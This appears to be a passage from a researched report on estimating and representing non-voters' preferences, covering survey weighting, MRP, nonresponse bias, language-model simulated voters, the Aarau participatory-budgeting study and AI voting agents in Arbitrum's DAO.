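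Researchers have also simulated full turnout. Adams and colleagues took their model of the 1980s elections, removed both reasons for abstaining, and predicted each respondent's vote from party, ideology and opinions of the candidates. The Democrats gained 2.6 points in 1980, 4.2 in 1984 and 2.0 in 1988, but would still have lost all three elections. Only the 1984 gain was clearly larger than the statistical error. For 2024, the Cooperative Election Study implies that full turnout would have raised Trump's winning margin from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and Good Authority found no sign that it would have changed the winner in any swing state or Senate race.

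In simulations of American elections in the 1980s, abstainers were only about 4 to 9 points more Democratic than voters, a much smaller difference than in Australia or Vaud. American abstainers may have resembled voters more closely, but the simulations may also have understated the difference. They assume that people would vote as their survey answers predict and that parties would run the same campaigns, whereas under a real compulsory voting law, abstainers start to pay attention and parties court them. An AI representative built from survey answers makes the first assumption too, so if Lijphart was right, it would represent abstainers as they are before anyone has tried to win their support.

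### Correcting for people who do not answer

All the survey figures above depend on who answered. Pew's 2024 study had a response rate of 3 percent, counting everyone originally invited to join its panel. Most of them never joined, and others joined but later left. Of the panel members Pew approached for the study, 91 percent took part.

When some groups of non-voters answer polls less often than others, pollsters first correct for this by weighting. If a group makes up 30 percent of non-voters but only 10 percent of the non-voters who answer, each answer from that group counts three times. Suppose 100 non-voters answer a question about a rent freeze. Ten are under 30, and seven of them (70 percent) are in favour. Of the other 90, 36 (40 percent) are in favour, so the raw result is 43 percent. If 30 percent of all non-voters are under 30, the weighted result is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 percent.

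In practice, pollsters weight on many characteristics at once. Pew gives each person a starting weight based on their chance of joining the panel, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the country on age, education, race, party and other traits. One of these is volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer for other things also volunteer for surveys. Pew then trims the most extreme weights so that a few unusual people cannot dominate the results, and finally adjusts the weights to match official turnout and the popular vote.

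Weighting works badly for small groups. If only one young, rural, Hispanic non-voter in Nevada answers, a large weight turns that person's opinions into those of thousands. Multilevel regression with poststratification, which pollsters shorten to MRP, is designed for this. It has four steps:

1. Divide the population into cells, each a combination of traits. Six age groups, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) make 6,120 cells, over three times the number of non-voters in Pew's 2024 sample.
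2. Fit a model in which a person's log-odds of supporting a measure equal an overall average plus an adjustment for each trait: one for age, one for education, one for ethnicity, one for state. The model treats the adjustments for, say, the 51 states as draws from a bell curve around zero, so it pulls states with few respondents towards the average.
3. Use the model to predict support in every cell, including the cells in which nobody answered.
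4. Multiply each cell's predicted support by the number of non-voters in it, add up the results, and divide by the total number of non-voters.

The pull towards the average in step 2 can be strong when few people answer. Suppose average support is 50 percent and states typically differ from this by about ten points. If four people answer in one state and all are in favour, a simple version of the model estimates support there at about 57 percent rather than 100. If 400 people answer and 80 percent are in favour, it estimates 78 percent. Step 4 is harder for non-voters because no census lists how many people in each cell did not vote. The pollster has to estimate those numbers too, from voter files or from surveys like the Census Bureau's.

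Weighting and MRP both assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who answer a survey have the same opinions as those who don't. If their opinions differ, the answers are missing not at random, and neither method can correct the estimate. Suppose 20 percent of non-voters answer a survey, and 50 percent of them support a measure, compared with 30 percent of those who don't answer. True support is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 percent. If the same pattern holds at every age and level of education, the survey shows 50 percent support in every group, so any weighted average of the groups is also 50 percent.

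A larger sample doesn't reduce the error, which is the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between them and those who do, here 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. With 1,000 answers, the pollster reports 50 percent with a margin of error of about 3 points. With 100,000 answers, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still off by 16 points. If the response rate were 3 percent and the difference in opinion were the same, the error would be over 19 points.

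This kind of error is a particular risk with non-voters, because the habits that keep people from voting, such as avoiding politics or distrusting officials, probably also keep them from answering surveys. A non-voter who spends 20 minutes on a political questionnaire may be more like a voter than like other non-voters. Pollsters can partly check for the problem among voters by using official vote totals, and Pew adjusts its sample to match them. But there is no official count of what non-voters would have chosen. Giving non-voters legislative seats would have the same problem, since *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition* would let people decline a seat and would keep drawing names until somebody accepted.

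A builder can at least calculate how far the missing answers could change the estimate. In the example, support among all non-voters could be anywhere from 10 percent, if nobody who failed to answer backs the measure, to 90 percent, if all of them do. Assuming that support among people who did not answer is within 10 points of support among those who did narrows the range to between 42 and 58 percent. The true figure in this example is outside that range, so the assumption needs some evidence.

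The best evidence comes from going back to the people who didn't answer. Pew already pays more, up to $20, to people from groups that are hard to reach. A builder could choose a few hundred of the non-voters who didn't answer at random, visit them at home and offer them more than $20. If 70 percent of them answered, and 30 percent of those backed the measure, the views of only 24 percent of non-voters would remain unknown. Support among non-voters would be between 27 and 51 percent, and if those who still didn't answer resembled the people who answered on the second attempt, it would be 34 percent.

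## Predicting silent people's views with language models

Visiting a few hundred homes is slow and expensive, and some people will still refuse to answer. A language model can fill in an answer for each of them within minutes. A simulated voter is a language model that a developer has instructed or trained to answer as a particular person or type of person would. Developers often call it a digital twin when it imitates one real person. The quality of its answers depends partly on the information the developer gives it.

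### Three ways to build a simulated voter

Demographic prompting needs the least information. The researcher describes a person in a few sentences and asks the model to answer as that person. Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short life stories based on real respondents to an American election survey. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 closely reproduced how most subgroups had voted, but that Argyle's team deliberately did not test whether it was right about individuals.

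Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, applied the method to the 2021 Czech election. They gave four OpenAI models a description in Czech of each of 3,880 survey respondents, such as a 43-year-old man in a village near Beroun with a full-time job and little interest in politics. The best models' predicted vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, similar to a good pre-election poll. But when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the election result directly, it was off by only 0.5 points, because its training text included the outcome. No model could have learned from its training text how abstainers would have voted, because nobody counted that.

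A second method gives the model a lot of information about one person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents scored 85 percent on questions from a long-running American survey. This score is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 percent of their answers, an agent that matched 68 percent of their original answers would score 85 percent. A later project, Twin-2K-500, replaced the interview with more than 500 survey answers from each of over 2,000 people and reported a relative score of 88 percent.

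The third method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Each training example pairs a description of a respondent with the answer that person gave, and training reduces the sum of −log P(answer | description) over all the examples. When the probability of a respondent's actual answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8, that example's term falls from 1.61 to 0.22. The model can then combine what it learned from the survey with what it had already learned from text.

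### Standing in for participants

In two of the projects that Lazar and Manuali reviewed, researchers trained models to take people's places in a collective decision. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On the site, 267 volunteers saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred, from a set of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

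The researchers fine-tuned six models on half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7 percent of the time and the next three about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models also mostly beat a rule that assumes people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side. When left-wing volunteers had picked one of Lula's proposals over one that was not his, the rule was right 71 percent of the time, while every model was right at least 80 percent of the time.

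The researchers also tested whether the predictions could help estimate what all 267 volunteers wanted from a small sample of them. They scored each proposal by its win rate, the share of comparisons it won. Win rates from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. With a 25 percent sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

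These models may have learned more about the proposals than about the people. The same 67 proposals appeared in training and testing, so the models could learn which ones nearly everyone liked. Leaving out some of the demographic traits made little difference to the group estimates. Predictions improved the estimates more when the model already had data on some of a person's own choices. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Even the volunteers whom the models predicted worst had chosen to spend time comparing policies on a website, so they are poor substitutes for abstainers.

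In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked what a model must get right to stand in for a person in a group decision. They used data from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who discussed questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, a separate AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write a participant's contributions and concluded that this was feasible.

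Under one proposal, a good stand-in need not copy a person's words, as long as the group reaches an equally good result. Let E[Q] be the expected value of the outcome to the participants. The error of a set of stand-ins is the largest gap between E[Q] with the real people and E[Q] with the stand-ins, across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. A blunt person's stand-in could therefore be polite without increasing the error, as long as its politeness didn't change E[Q].

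This standard can be too easy to meet when the person being represented is always in the minority. Suppose four people always outvote a fifth. A stand-in that voted at random on the fifth person's behalf would never change the result, so it would pass. A builder would have to include procedures in which that person's contribution could change the result, such as one that requires everyone's consent.

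### How much a personal history adds

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of digital twins, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 to join 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The participants' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

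The researchers scored each answer by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answered 6 when its person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83. The measure is generous, because even random answers scored 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a twin given the person's full history scored 0.748. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable.

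The history helped more with telling people apart. Across all outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts alone. The correlation was still weak, and it was lower on political questions. The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Their average answer to a question missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error from asking eight to ten people at random.

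Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. Peng and colleagues did not compare voters with non-voters, but American non-voters tend to have less formal education, so twins may also be less accurate for them. The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people they simulated did not. A twin of someone who has never heard of a housing bill may therefore give a well-informed opinion about it, when the person's honest answer would be "I don't know".

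### Groups as outsiders see them

Models can also get whole groups wrong in a consistent direction. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) summarises two problems that Angelina Wang and colleagues identified. The first is misportrayal, in which a model told to answer as a member of a group more often gives outsiders' views of the group than members' views of themselves. This is worst for marginalised groups. The second is flattening, in which the model makes members of a group too alike. Much of the writing about non-voters comes from journalists, campaigners and academics who vote, so a model asked to speak as a non-voter could easily repeat these writers' theories of apathy.

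Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Descriptions of nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were more uniform and contained more words that set the group apart from white people or men. Although all prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of responses for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other ethnic groups. Presenting the traits in an interview format, or implying them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", reduced stereotyping and brought survey answers closer to those of real people. A builder can therefore reduce the problem just by rewording the prompt, but this also means that a constituency's apparent opinions depend partly on how the builder introduces it.

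Small models' predictions can also barely depend on the group they are supposed to represent. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the whole demographic identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The predicted answers moved by less than 2 percent of their error, and not consistently towards the new group's real answers. For instance, a prediction 20 points from the truth would move by less than half a point.

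The model contained better information than its answers reflected. In one small part of its network, the distances between its representations of different groups partly matched how much those groups disagree in surveys. Robbani used that part to make predictions that were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but they still showed almost nothing about which group supported a given measure more.

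*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of contrast in 14 small open models. The models' internal links between voter types and German parties varied less between groups than real votes do. For some models, rewording the description of a voter without changing its meaning noticeably changed the predictions.

### One trait at a time

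Left-out people often belong to several small groups at once. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models can combine traits when predicting people's answers. They asked eight models how 1,000 people with one, two or three given traits would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys, and compared the predictions with the answers of real people with those traits.

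In people's real answers, the effects of traits roughly add up. Suppose 50 percent of the public supports a measure, and support is 10 points higher among renters and 7 points higher among people under 30. About 67 percent of renters under 30 would then support it.

To find out which traits a model had used, the researchers examined its mistakes. A model might make one characteristic error about Black people and another about Republicans. If it used both traits when asked about Black Republicans, it should make both errors. Instead, in 75 to 82 percent of cases, the error from a single trait explained the result better than the two combined. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 78 percent. Because of random variation, it would have been about 40 percent even if the model combined traits perfectly, and 84 percent if it always dropped one. With three traits, the models behaved in at least 90 percent of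 cases as if they had used only one or two.

Models often dropped race and religion, although these had the strongest effects on real opinions. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities such as Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish or atheist, while it kept "White" more often than the real answers justified. The researchers could examine two open models before and after preference training, and both showed the pattern before it. Recruiting more diverse raters may therefore do little to fix it.

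Rare combinations such as Republican atheists were no harder to simulate than common ones, once the researchers accounted for having few real people to compare them with. The researchers also disagree with the usual account of flattening, because in their data the models made groups too similar to each other but spread answers within each group slightly too widely. Peng and colleagues found that twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. These results need not conflict, since a model can spread its guesses widely when asked about 1,000 people at once and still give nearly the same answer each time it plays one of them.

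For most of these groups, a simpler method is to add up real survey figures for single traits. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this, on average 6 percent of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match its actual answers, compared with 24 percent for GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The same respondents supplied both the single-trait figures and the actual answers, which makes the addition look somewhat more accurate than it is, but the gap is large. A builder who has good survey tables for renters and for young people would do better to add them up than to ask such a model about young renters. Pollsters' multilevel regression already does something close to this.

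### People in poorer countries

Foreigners and migrants make up a large share of people without a vote. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of nine open models with real answers to 160 questions from the World Values Survey in 59 countries. Most models were more accurate for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet. The model with the highest average accuracy, GLM-4-9B, was also among the more uneven across countries.

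On more than half of the survey questions, GLM-4-9B's simulated Iraqis gave answers closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. For example, more than 95 percent of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans, but the model predicted around 40 percent for both.

Prompting in the local language sometimes helped a lot. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. A large Qwen model prompted in English predicted that all of them would choose freedom, but when prompted in Arabic it predicted that 79 percent would choose security. Across countries, this method sometimes just moved the advantage from one language group to another. Giving the models the group's real answers to related questions was more reliable and nearly halved the unevenness in GLM-4-9B's performance between countries,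 but it requires someone to have surveyed the group already.

### When the model expects someone to abstain

A model may give no party preference for abstainers. Neruda and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a person had voted and the party the person would likely have chosen if they had. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, gave no party preference for 62 percent of people, and it put the probability of voting at exactly zero for nearly all of those people. GPT-4o-mini gave no preference for 2.65 percent. The larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 always gave one.

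When asked how nonvoters would have voted, the smaller models apparently treated them as having no preferences. A builder would notice the blank answers but could easily overlook how the method combines the rest. It weights each person's contribution to party p as P(p) × P(voted). This makes sense for forecasting an election, but it counts someone with a 10 percent chance of voting a ninth as much as someone with a 90 percent chance. To estimate what abstainers want, a builder would have to weight by the probability of not voting. Even then, the larger models' answers might only reflect the votes of similar people who did turn out.

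### What fine-tuning on a biased sample repairs

If fine-tuning could correct for an unrepresentative sample, a builder could train a model on the few non-voters who answer surveys. Holtdirk and colleagues tested something close to this with a survey on the 2017 German election. They fine-tuned small open models to predict how respondents had voted, with "did not vote" as one option. They trained the models on different groups of respondents and tested them on a random fifth of all respondents.

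When the researchers trained on students alone, who were 6 percent of respondents, their fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters came considerably closer to the overall vote shares than conventional statistical methods did. Before fine-tuning, the models tended to predict too many votes for the far right and far left and too few non-voters. The researchers think fine-tuned models can draw on both the students' answers and information about everyone else from their earlier training. With data from the state of Thuringia alone, the largest fine-tuned model was better than conventional methods at predicting individuals, but no better at predicting vote shares. Both overestimated the Christian Democrats and underestimated the Greens, as one would expect from Thuringian data.

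Fine-tuning failed with the smallest group, unemployed people, who were 2 percent of respondents. The fine-tuned models predicted too many non-voters and did no better than before training. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, did slightly better than all of them. With a large random sample, fine-tuning had no advantage over conventional methods, which are cheaper to run. So fine-tuning was most useful with a lopsided sample of moderate size, particularly when the model could learn about the missing people from other sources.

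That condition is doubtful for people who avoid both elections and surveys. Everyone in the German data had been interviewed face to face, and the researchers excluded anyone whose vote choice was missing. They could test whether students' answers help predict pensioners' votes, but not whether the answers of people who agree to interviews help predict the views of people who refuse. Their models also learned to answer "did not vote" for abstainers, which is correct but doesn't show what those people wanted.

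### Whether newer models do better

Many of these results come from old or small models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints the Brazilian study with its original six models, the newest from 2024, and Robbani's main result comes from a 2023 model. Larger and newer models predict some things better. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38 percent smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on two of the Pew surveys.

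When given two traits, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped one about as often as the older model did. The researchers tried telling two older models to use both traits or to reason step by step, but neither instruction fixed this. Peng and colleagues also ran their twins on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' histories. None did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.23. Lutz and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters portrayed groups better than one with 70 billion. Stronger models released since then may handle combinations of traits better, but these comparisons give no reason to assume that they do.

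### The people with the least data

More information about a person should make their twin better, but some people leave behind much less than others. Dahiya, who works for Semilattice, a company that sells simulated audiences, built a system from the public writing of small merchants. It starts from "seed" people who have written at least a minimum amount, assigns all other writing to the most similar seed person, and trains a separate model on each cluster. The company discarded clusters on which training failed. A merchant who has written two short posts would get the opinions of a similar merchant who has written more, and one who has written nothing would not appear.

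Predictions are hardest to check for people who never answer surveys. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could score only groups with at least 20 real respondents, and Jian and colleagues required more than 10. To show that a model is accurate for people who never answer, a builder needs some of their answers, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Good results for people who do answer are weak evidence of accuracy for those who don't if the absent answers are missing not at random.

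A builder can check a model's predictions about silent people only by getting answers from some of them and keeping those answers out of the training data. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of abstainers support a rent freeze. The builder visits 200 abstainers, chosen at random, and persuades them all to answer. The model had predicted 60 percent support among these 200 too, but only 42 percent are in favour. The builder can then subtract 18 points from the model's estimate for all abstainers.

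After that correction, the model adds little unless its predictions distinguish supporters from opponents. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real answers, they can at best make n interviews as informative as n / (1 − r²). Peng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.20, which would make 200 interviews as informative as about 208. A correlation of 0.8 would make them as informative as about 556, but the builder would still need the interviews to find out that the correlation was that high.

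## Casting ballots for abstainers: the Aarau study

A model that is often wrong about individuals could still produce the right election result if its mistakes cancel out in the count. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested this on a real local vote. They had language models fill in ballots for voters who resembled abstainers, then compared the results with what those voters had chosen.

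### The voters and the models

In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs, a practice called participatory budgeting. Residents proposed the projects, and 33 reached the ballot, from a 500-franc project called Ways of Remembering to a 25,000-franc water playground. Each of the 1,703 voters spread ten points over at least three projects. In a survey the town ran before the vote, 3,314 people voted on five hypothetical projects, and 505 of them later took part in the real vote.

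Majumdar and colleagues turned each person's survey answers into a profile covering political interests, demographic facts such as age and education, the kinds of project the person supported, and what they wanted from the result, such as value for money. They gave a language model the profile and the list of projects with their costs, and asked which projects such a person would prefer. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, without fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a conventional neural network to predict ballots from the same answers.

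The models filled in several kinds of ballot. Voters pick one project on a single-choice ballot and several on an approval ballot. On a score ballot, used only for the hypothetical projects, they rate each project from 1 to 5. On a cumulative ballot, used only for the real vote, they divide ten points among projects. The researchers also simulated single-choice votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections for about 17,000 people from an academic survey.

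The researchers had no data on how abstainers would have voted, so they looked for voters who resembled them. They used three models of abstention: low digital skills, low political engagement and low trust in institutions. Among 252 people who had voted and answered surveys both before and after the vote, 115 fit the first model, 126 the second and 106 the third, with some overlap. The survey questions were rough proxies for these traits. The trust questions asked people after the vote whether they were satisfied with its outcome, so a keen voter whose favourite project had lost could be classed as distrustful.

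### Measuring a match

To compare an AI ballot with the person's own, the researchers took every pair of projects that the person had ranked one above the other and calculated how often the AI ballot put them in the same order. Suppose a person gives three projects 4, 2 and 1 points, and the AI ballot gives them 4, 1 and 2. The AI ballot has two of the three pairs in the right order, so it scores 67 percent.

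For election results, the researchers treated every winner as ranked above every loser. This makes the measure strict. Suppose people's ballots fund two of five projects, and the AI ballots fund one of those two and one other. Only two of the six winner-loser pairs match, which gives a score of 33 percent.

### The method of equal shares

Cities usually fund the most popular project first, then the next most popular one they can still afford, until the money runs out. Aarau instead used the method of equal shares, which splits the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supports. In the version Majumdar and colleagues describe, the count starts with the project that has the most votes and funds it if its supporters' remaining shares cover the cost.

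Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six approve project A, which costs 60, and five of those six also approve project B, which costs 40. The other four approve only project C, which also costs 40. Picking by popularity funds A and B, so C's four supporters get nothing. Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend. A's six supporters spend all their money on A and have nothing left for B. C's four supporters have 40 between them, which is enough to fund C.

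If three of C's four supporters don't vote, the seven remaining voters have about 14 each. C's one remaining supporter can't pay for it, so C loses. Accurate AI ballots for the three absent voters would restore the original result. But if the AI wrongly gave their votes to B, B would have eight votes and come first in the count. After paying for B, its supporters would have too little left to fund A, so the AI's mistake would also hurt people who had cast their own ballots.

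### Poor ballots, better results

In the real Aarau vote, the AI ballots matched people's preferences only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the hypothetical projects and 84.5 percent for the US elections. The models relied most on what people had said about the kinds of project they supported. Leaving this out reduced the match by 18.1 percent, while leaving out political interests reduced it by 3.5 percent.

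The two Aarau figures are no better than chance. A ballot that approved three of the 33 projects at random would put a given pair in the right order with probability 3/33 × 30/32, or about 9 percent. A ballot that approved two of the five hypothetical projects at random would do so 30 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers averaged over different models and kinds of ballot, but it gives little reason to think the models could predict what individual residents wanted.

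The American task was much easier. There were only two candidates, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and the profiles included each person's party and ideology. The models still got the margins wrong. In the 2016 sample, the leading candidate was ahead by 4 percentage points in people's actual preferences and by 14 in GPT-3.5's ballots.

In the Aarau votes, the winners chosen by AI ballots matched those chosen by people much better than the ballots themselves matched. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the winners matched about 70 percent of the time on average, which was 31.6 percent higher than when the researchers picked winners by popularity. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which can raise the score, but the score was still 22.8 percent higher when the researchers compared the same number of winners.

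Random errors in individual ballots may have cancelled out. But equal shares might also pick many of the same projects almost regardless of the votes cast. With 1,703 voters, each share of Aarau's budget was about 29 francs, so 18 supporters could pay for Ways of Remembering, while the water playground needed 852, half of all voters. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need very little support and so tend to keep winning when the voters or their choices change. When they removed 80 percent of voters at random and added no AI ballots, equal shares still selected about 84 percent of the original winners.

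Running equal shares on random ballots would be a simple way to separate these explanations. If the winners still matched about 70 percent of the time, the result would not be due to the language models.

### Putting the absent voters back

The researchers then removed the voters who resembled abstainers and replaced some or all of them with AI ballots. They measured how much of the lost match this recovered:

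(match with AI ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

Recovery is the share of the lost match that AI ballots restore. If the absences reduced the match from 100 to 80 percent and AI ballots raised it to 90 percent, recovery would be 50 percent. Under equal shares, recovery was up to 50 percent higher when GPT-3.5 cast ballots for 94 of the 126 people with low engagement than when it replaced randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40 percent for people with low digital skills and 25 percent for those with low trust.

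These percentages come from very few projects. Under equal shares, AI ballots corrected the result for three projects in the low-skills group, two in the low-engagement group and three in the low-trust group. For random groups of the same sizes, they corrected between 1.3 and 2.4 on average. The advantage of representing likely abstainers therefore averaged about 0.7 of a project. For low engagement and low trust, every correction restored a project that had lost because its supporters were absent. But in the vote on hypothetical projects, there was nothing to restore because equal shares produced the same winners without these people.

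The larger problem is that all the "abstainers" had voted. They had also filled in two surveys, which makes them unusual even among voters. In the data from the real vote, 78.3 percent of participants leaned left, and two thirds were in the top two education categories. People who ignored both the vote and the surveys may want different things, and the study has no ballots from them to check this against.

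A builder might not need a language model for this task. The neural network matched individual ballots 1.7 percent better than the language models did, and collective results 2.9 percent better. It had the advantage of training on real ballots, but a town that has held one such vote would have those too. All six language models are nearly two years old or older, so current ones may do better.

The language models also changed their choices when the researchers changed the kind of ballot. GPT-4o mini's choices on different ballots agreed 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for people. The figure for people is somewhat inflated, because in the real vote the researchers derived single-choice and approval ballots from the points people had given. Still, a builder could change the preferences attributed to an absent person by choosing a different ballot.

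Majumdar and colleagues have in mind AI ballots for people who want to take part but face barriers, and do not recommend replacing people who choose to abstain. They think the ballots should help bring those who face barriers back, so that AI ballots become unnecessary. But their three groups can't identify such people, since someone who distrusts the town council may be staying away on purpose. An official would have to ask people whether they want to take part, and could offer a paper ballot or help with the website at the same time.

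### What people tell an AI that will vote for them

The people in Aarau were not instructing an AI when they answered their surveys. People who know that an AI will act on their answers have to decide how much to tell it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) studies this decision with a mathematical model of two people, Alice and Bob.

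Each person has an ideal outcome θ and chooses how much to reveal, α, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The AI has a default guess μ about what people generally want. On average, it reports λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ, where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their ideal, plus the burden of revealing information, such as the time it takes. The burden of revealing everything is infinite, so nobody does.

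Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on a level of spending from 0 to 10, and the AI's default guess is 4. Let λ(α) = α and the cost be −ln(1 − α). If Alice wants 7 and Bob wants 1, each reveals 8/9 of the maximum, and neither can do better by changing only their own answer. The decision is 4, the same as if they had spoken for themselves. If both want 7, each reveals only 2/3 of the maximum because the other's report already helps, and the decision is 6 instead of 7. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that people whose ideals are equally far from the default reveal more when they disagree than when they agree.

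The problem grows with the size of the group. Chen and colleagues analyse only two people, but the same formulas work for more. If ten people all want 7, each reveals about a quarter of the maximum, and the decision is about 4.8. With 18 or more, nobody reveals anything and the decision is 4, the AI's default. A similar problem arises in the calculus of voting, where one vote matters too little to justify the trip to the polls. An AI representative makes the trip unnecessary, but people still have to tell it what they want. Unless abstainers who share an unusual view feel a duty to instruct their representatives properly, those representatives could all argue for the ordinary view instead.

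In this model people can withhold information but can't lie. In practice, Alice could exaggerate. If she wants 7 and Bob wants 1, the average of their full, honest reports is 4, but if she claims to want 10, it rises to 5.5. Under equal shares, a voter who expects others to pay for a popular project can be tempted to leave it off the ballot and save their share for something else.

Honest people can also have trouble explaining what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did so better through instructions, and for the rest both worked equally well. A builder who offers only one method will therefore represent some people worse than necessary.

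### AI delegates in online organisations

People have already let AI agents vote for them in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online groups that manage shared funds and software, and their members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Turnout is often well below 10 percent of eligible members, according to *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers built an AI voter and tested it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. They instructed it to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long run, which makes it a trustee for the whole group rather than a representative of any particular member. They report that its choices agreed strongly with the actual outcomes. But it could see how the voting was going and how token prices moved in the days around each vote, so this agreement is weak evidence of good judgement.

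A project called Event Horizon went further and gave AI agents real votes in Arbitrum, one of the larger DAOs. In September 2024, Arbitrum lent the project the voting power of 7 million ARB tokens for a year. Event Horizon had proposed to share this power among "the tens of thousands of small voters" whose own holdings were too small to matter. By its own account, only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal during the first six months.

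Event Horizon concluded that people lacked the time to follow the debates, and switched to AI agents that users could set up in under two minutes by answering a few questions. Within two weeks there were about 150 agents, each with the voting power of roughly 43,000 ARB, which made each one about the 65th-largest voter in a typical vote. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and intervene, but by default it kept voting indefinitely. Fake accounts were a problem, and Event Horizon tightened its checks after an incident. It also proposed that its whole bloc abstain whenever the bloc could decide the outcome. This would have protected Arbitrum from manipulation, but it would also have prevented the agents from ever changing a result.

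Other members objected that they had never agreed to this. One wrote in *Event Horizon Updates*, a forum discussion, that the plan had been to empower people who had something to say, but few humans had voted and many of those were already established delegates. The member also thought the experiment showed that ordinary users were not interested, even when offered a share of 7 million votes. If so, the agents were mostly turning answers to a two-minute questionnaire into a permanent and very large vote.

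In May 2025, L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original plan, asked members in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* whether to keep, cut or end the loan. One member preferred to keep it because Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, and the 7 million votes helped. For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether the agents voted as their users wished. The largest group voted to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and Arbitrum's treasury took back the rest, according to the proposal's forum thread. Several voters said they liked the idea of AI agents but wanted to approve such a change first. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the platform had more than 200 agents at its peak, and that the project effectively ended when Arbitrum did not renew the loan.

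### Whether the mistakes cancel out

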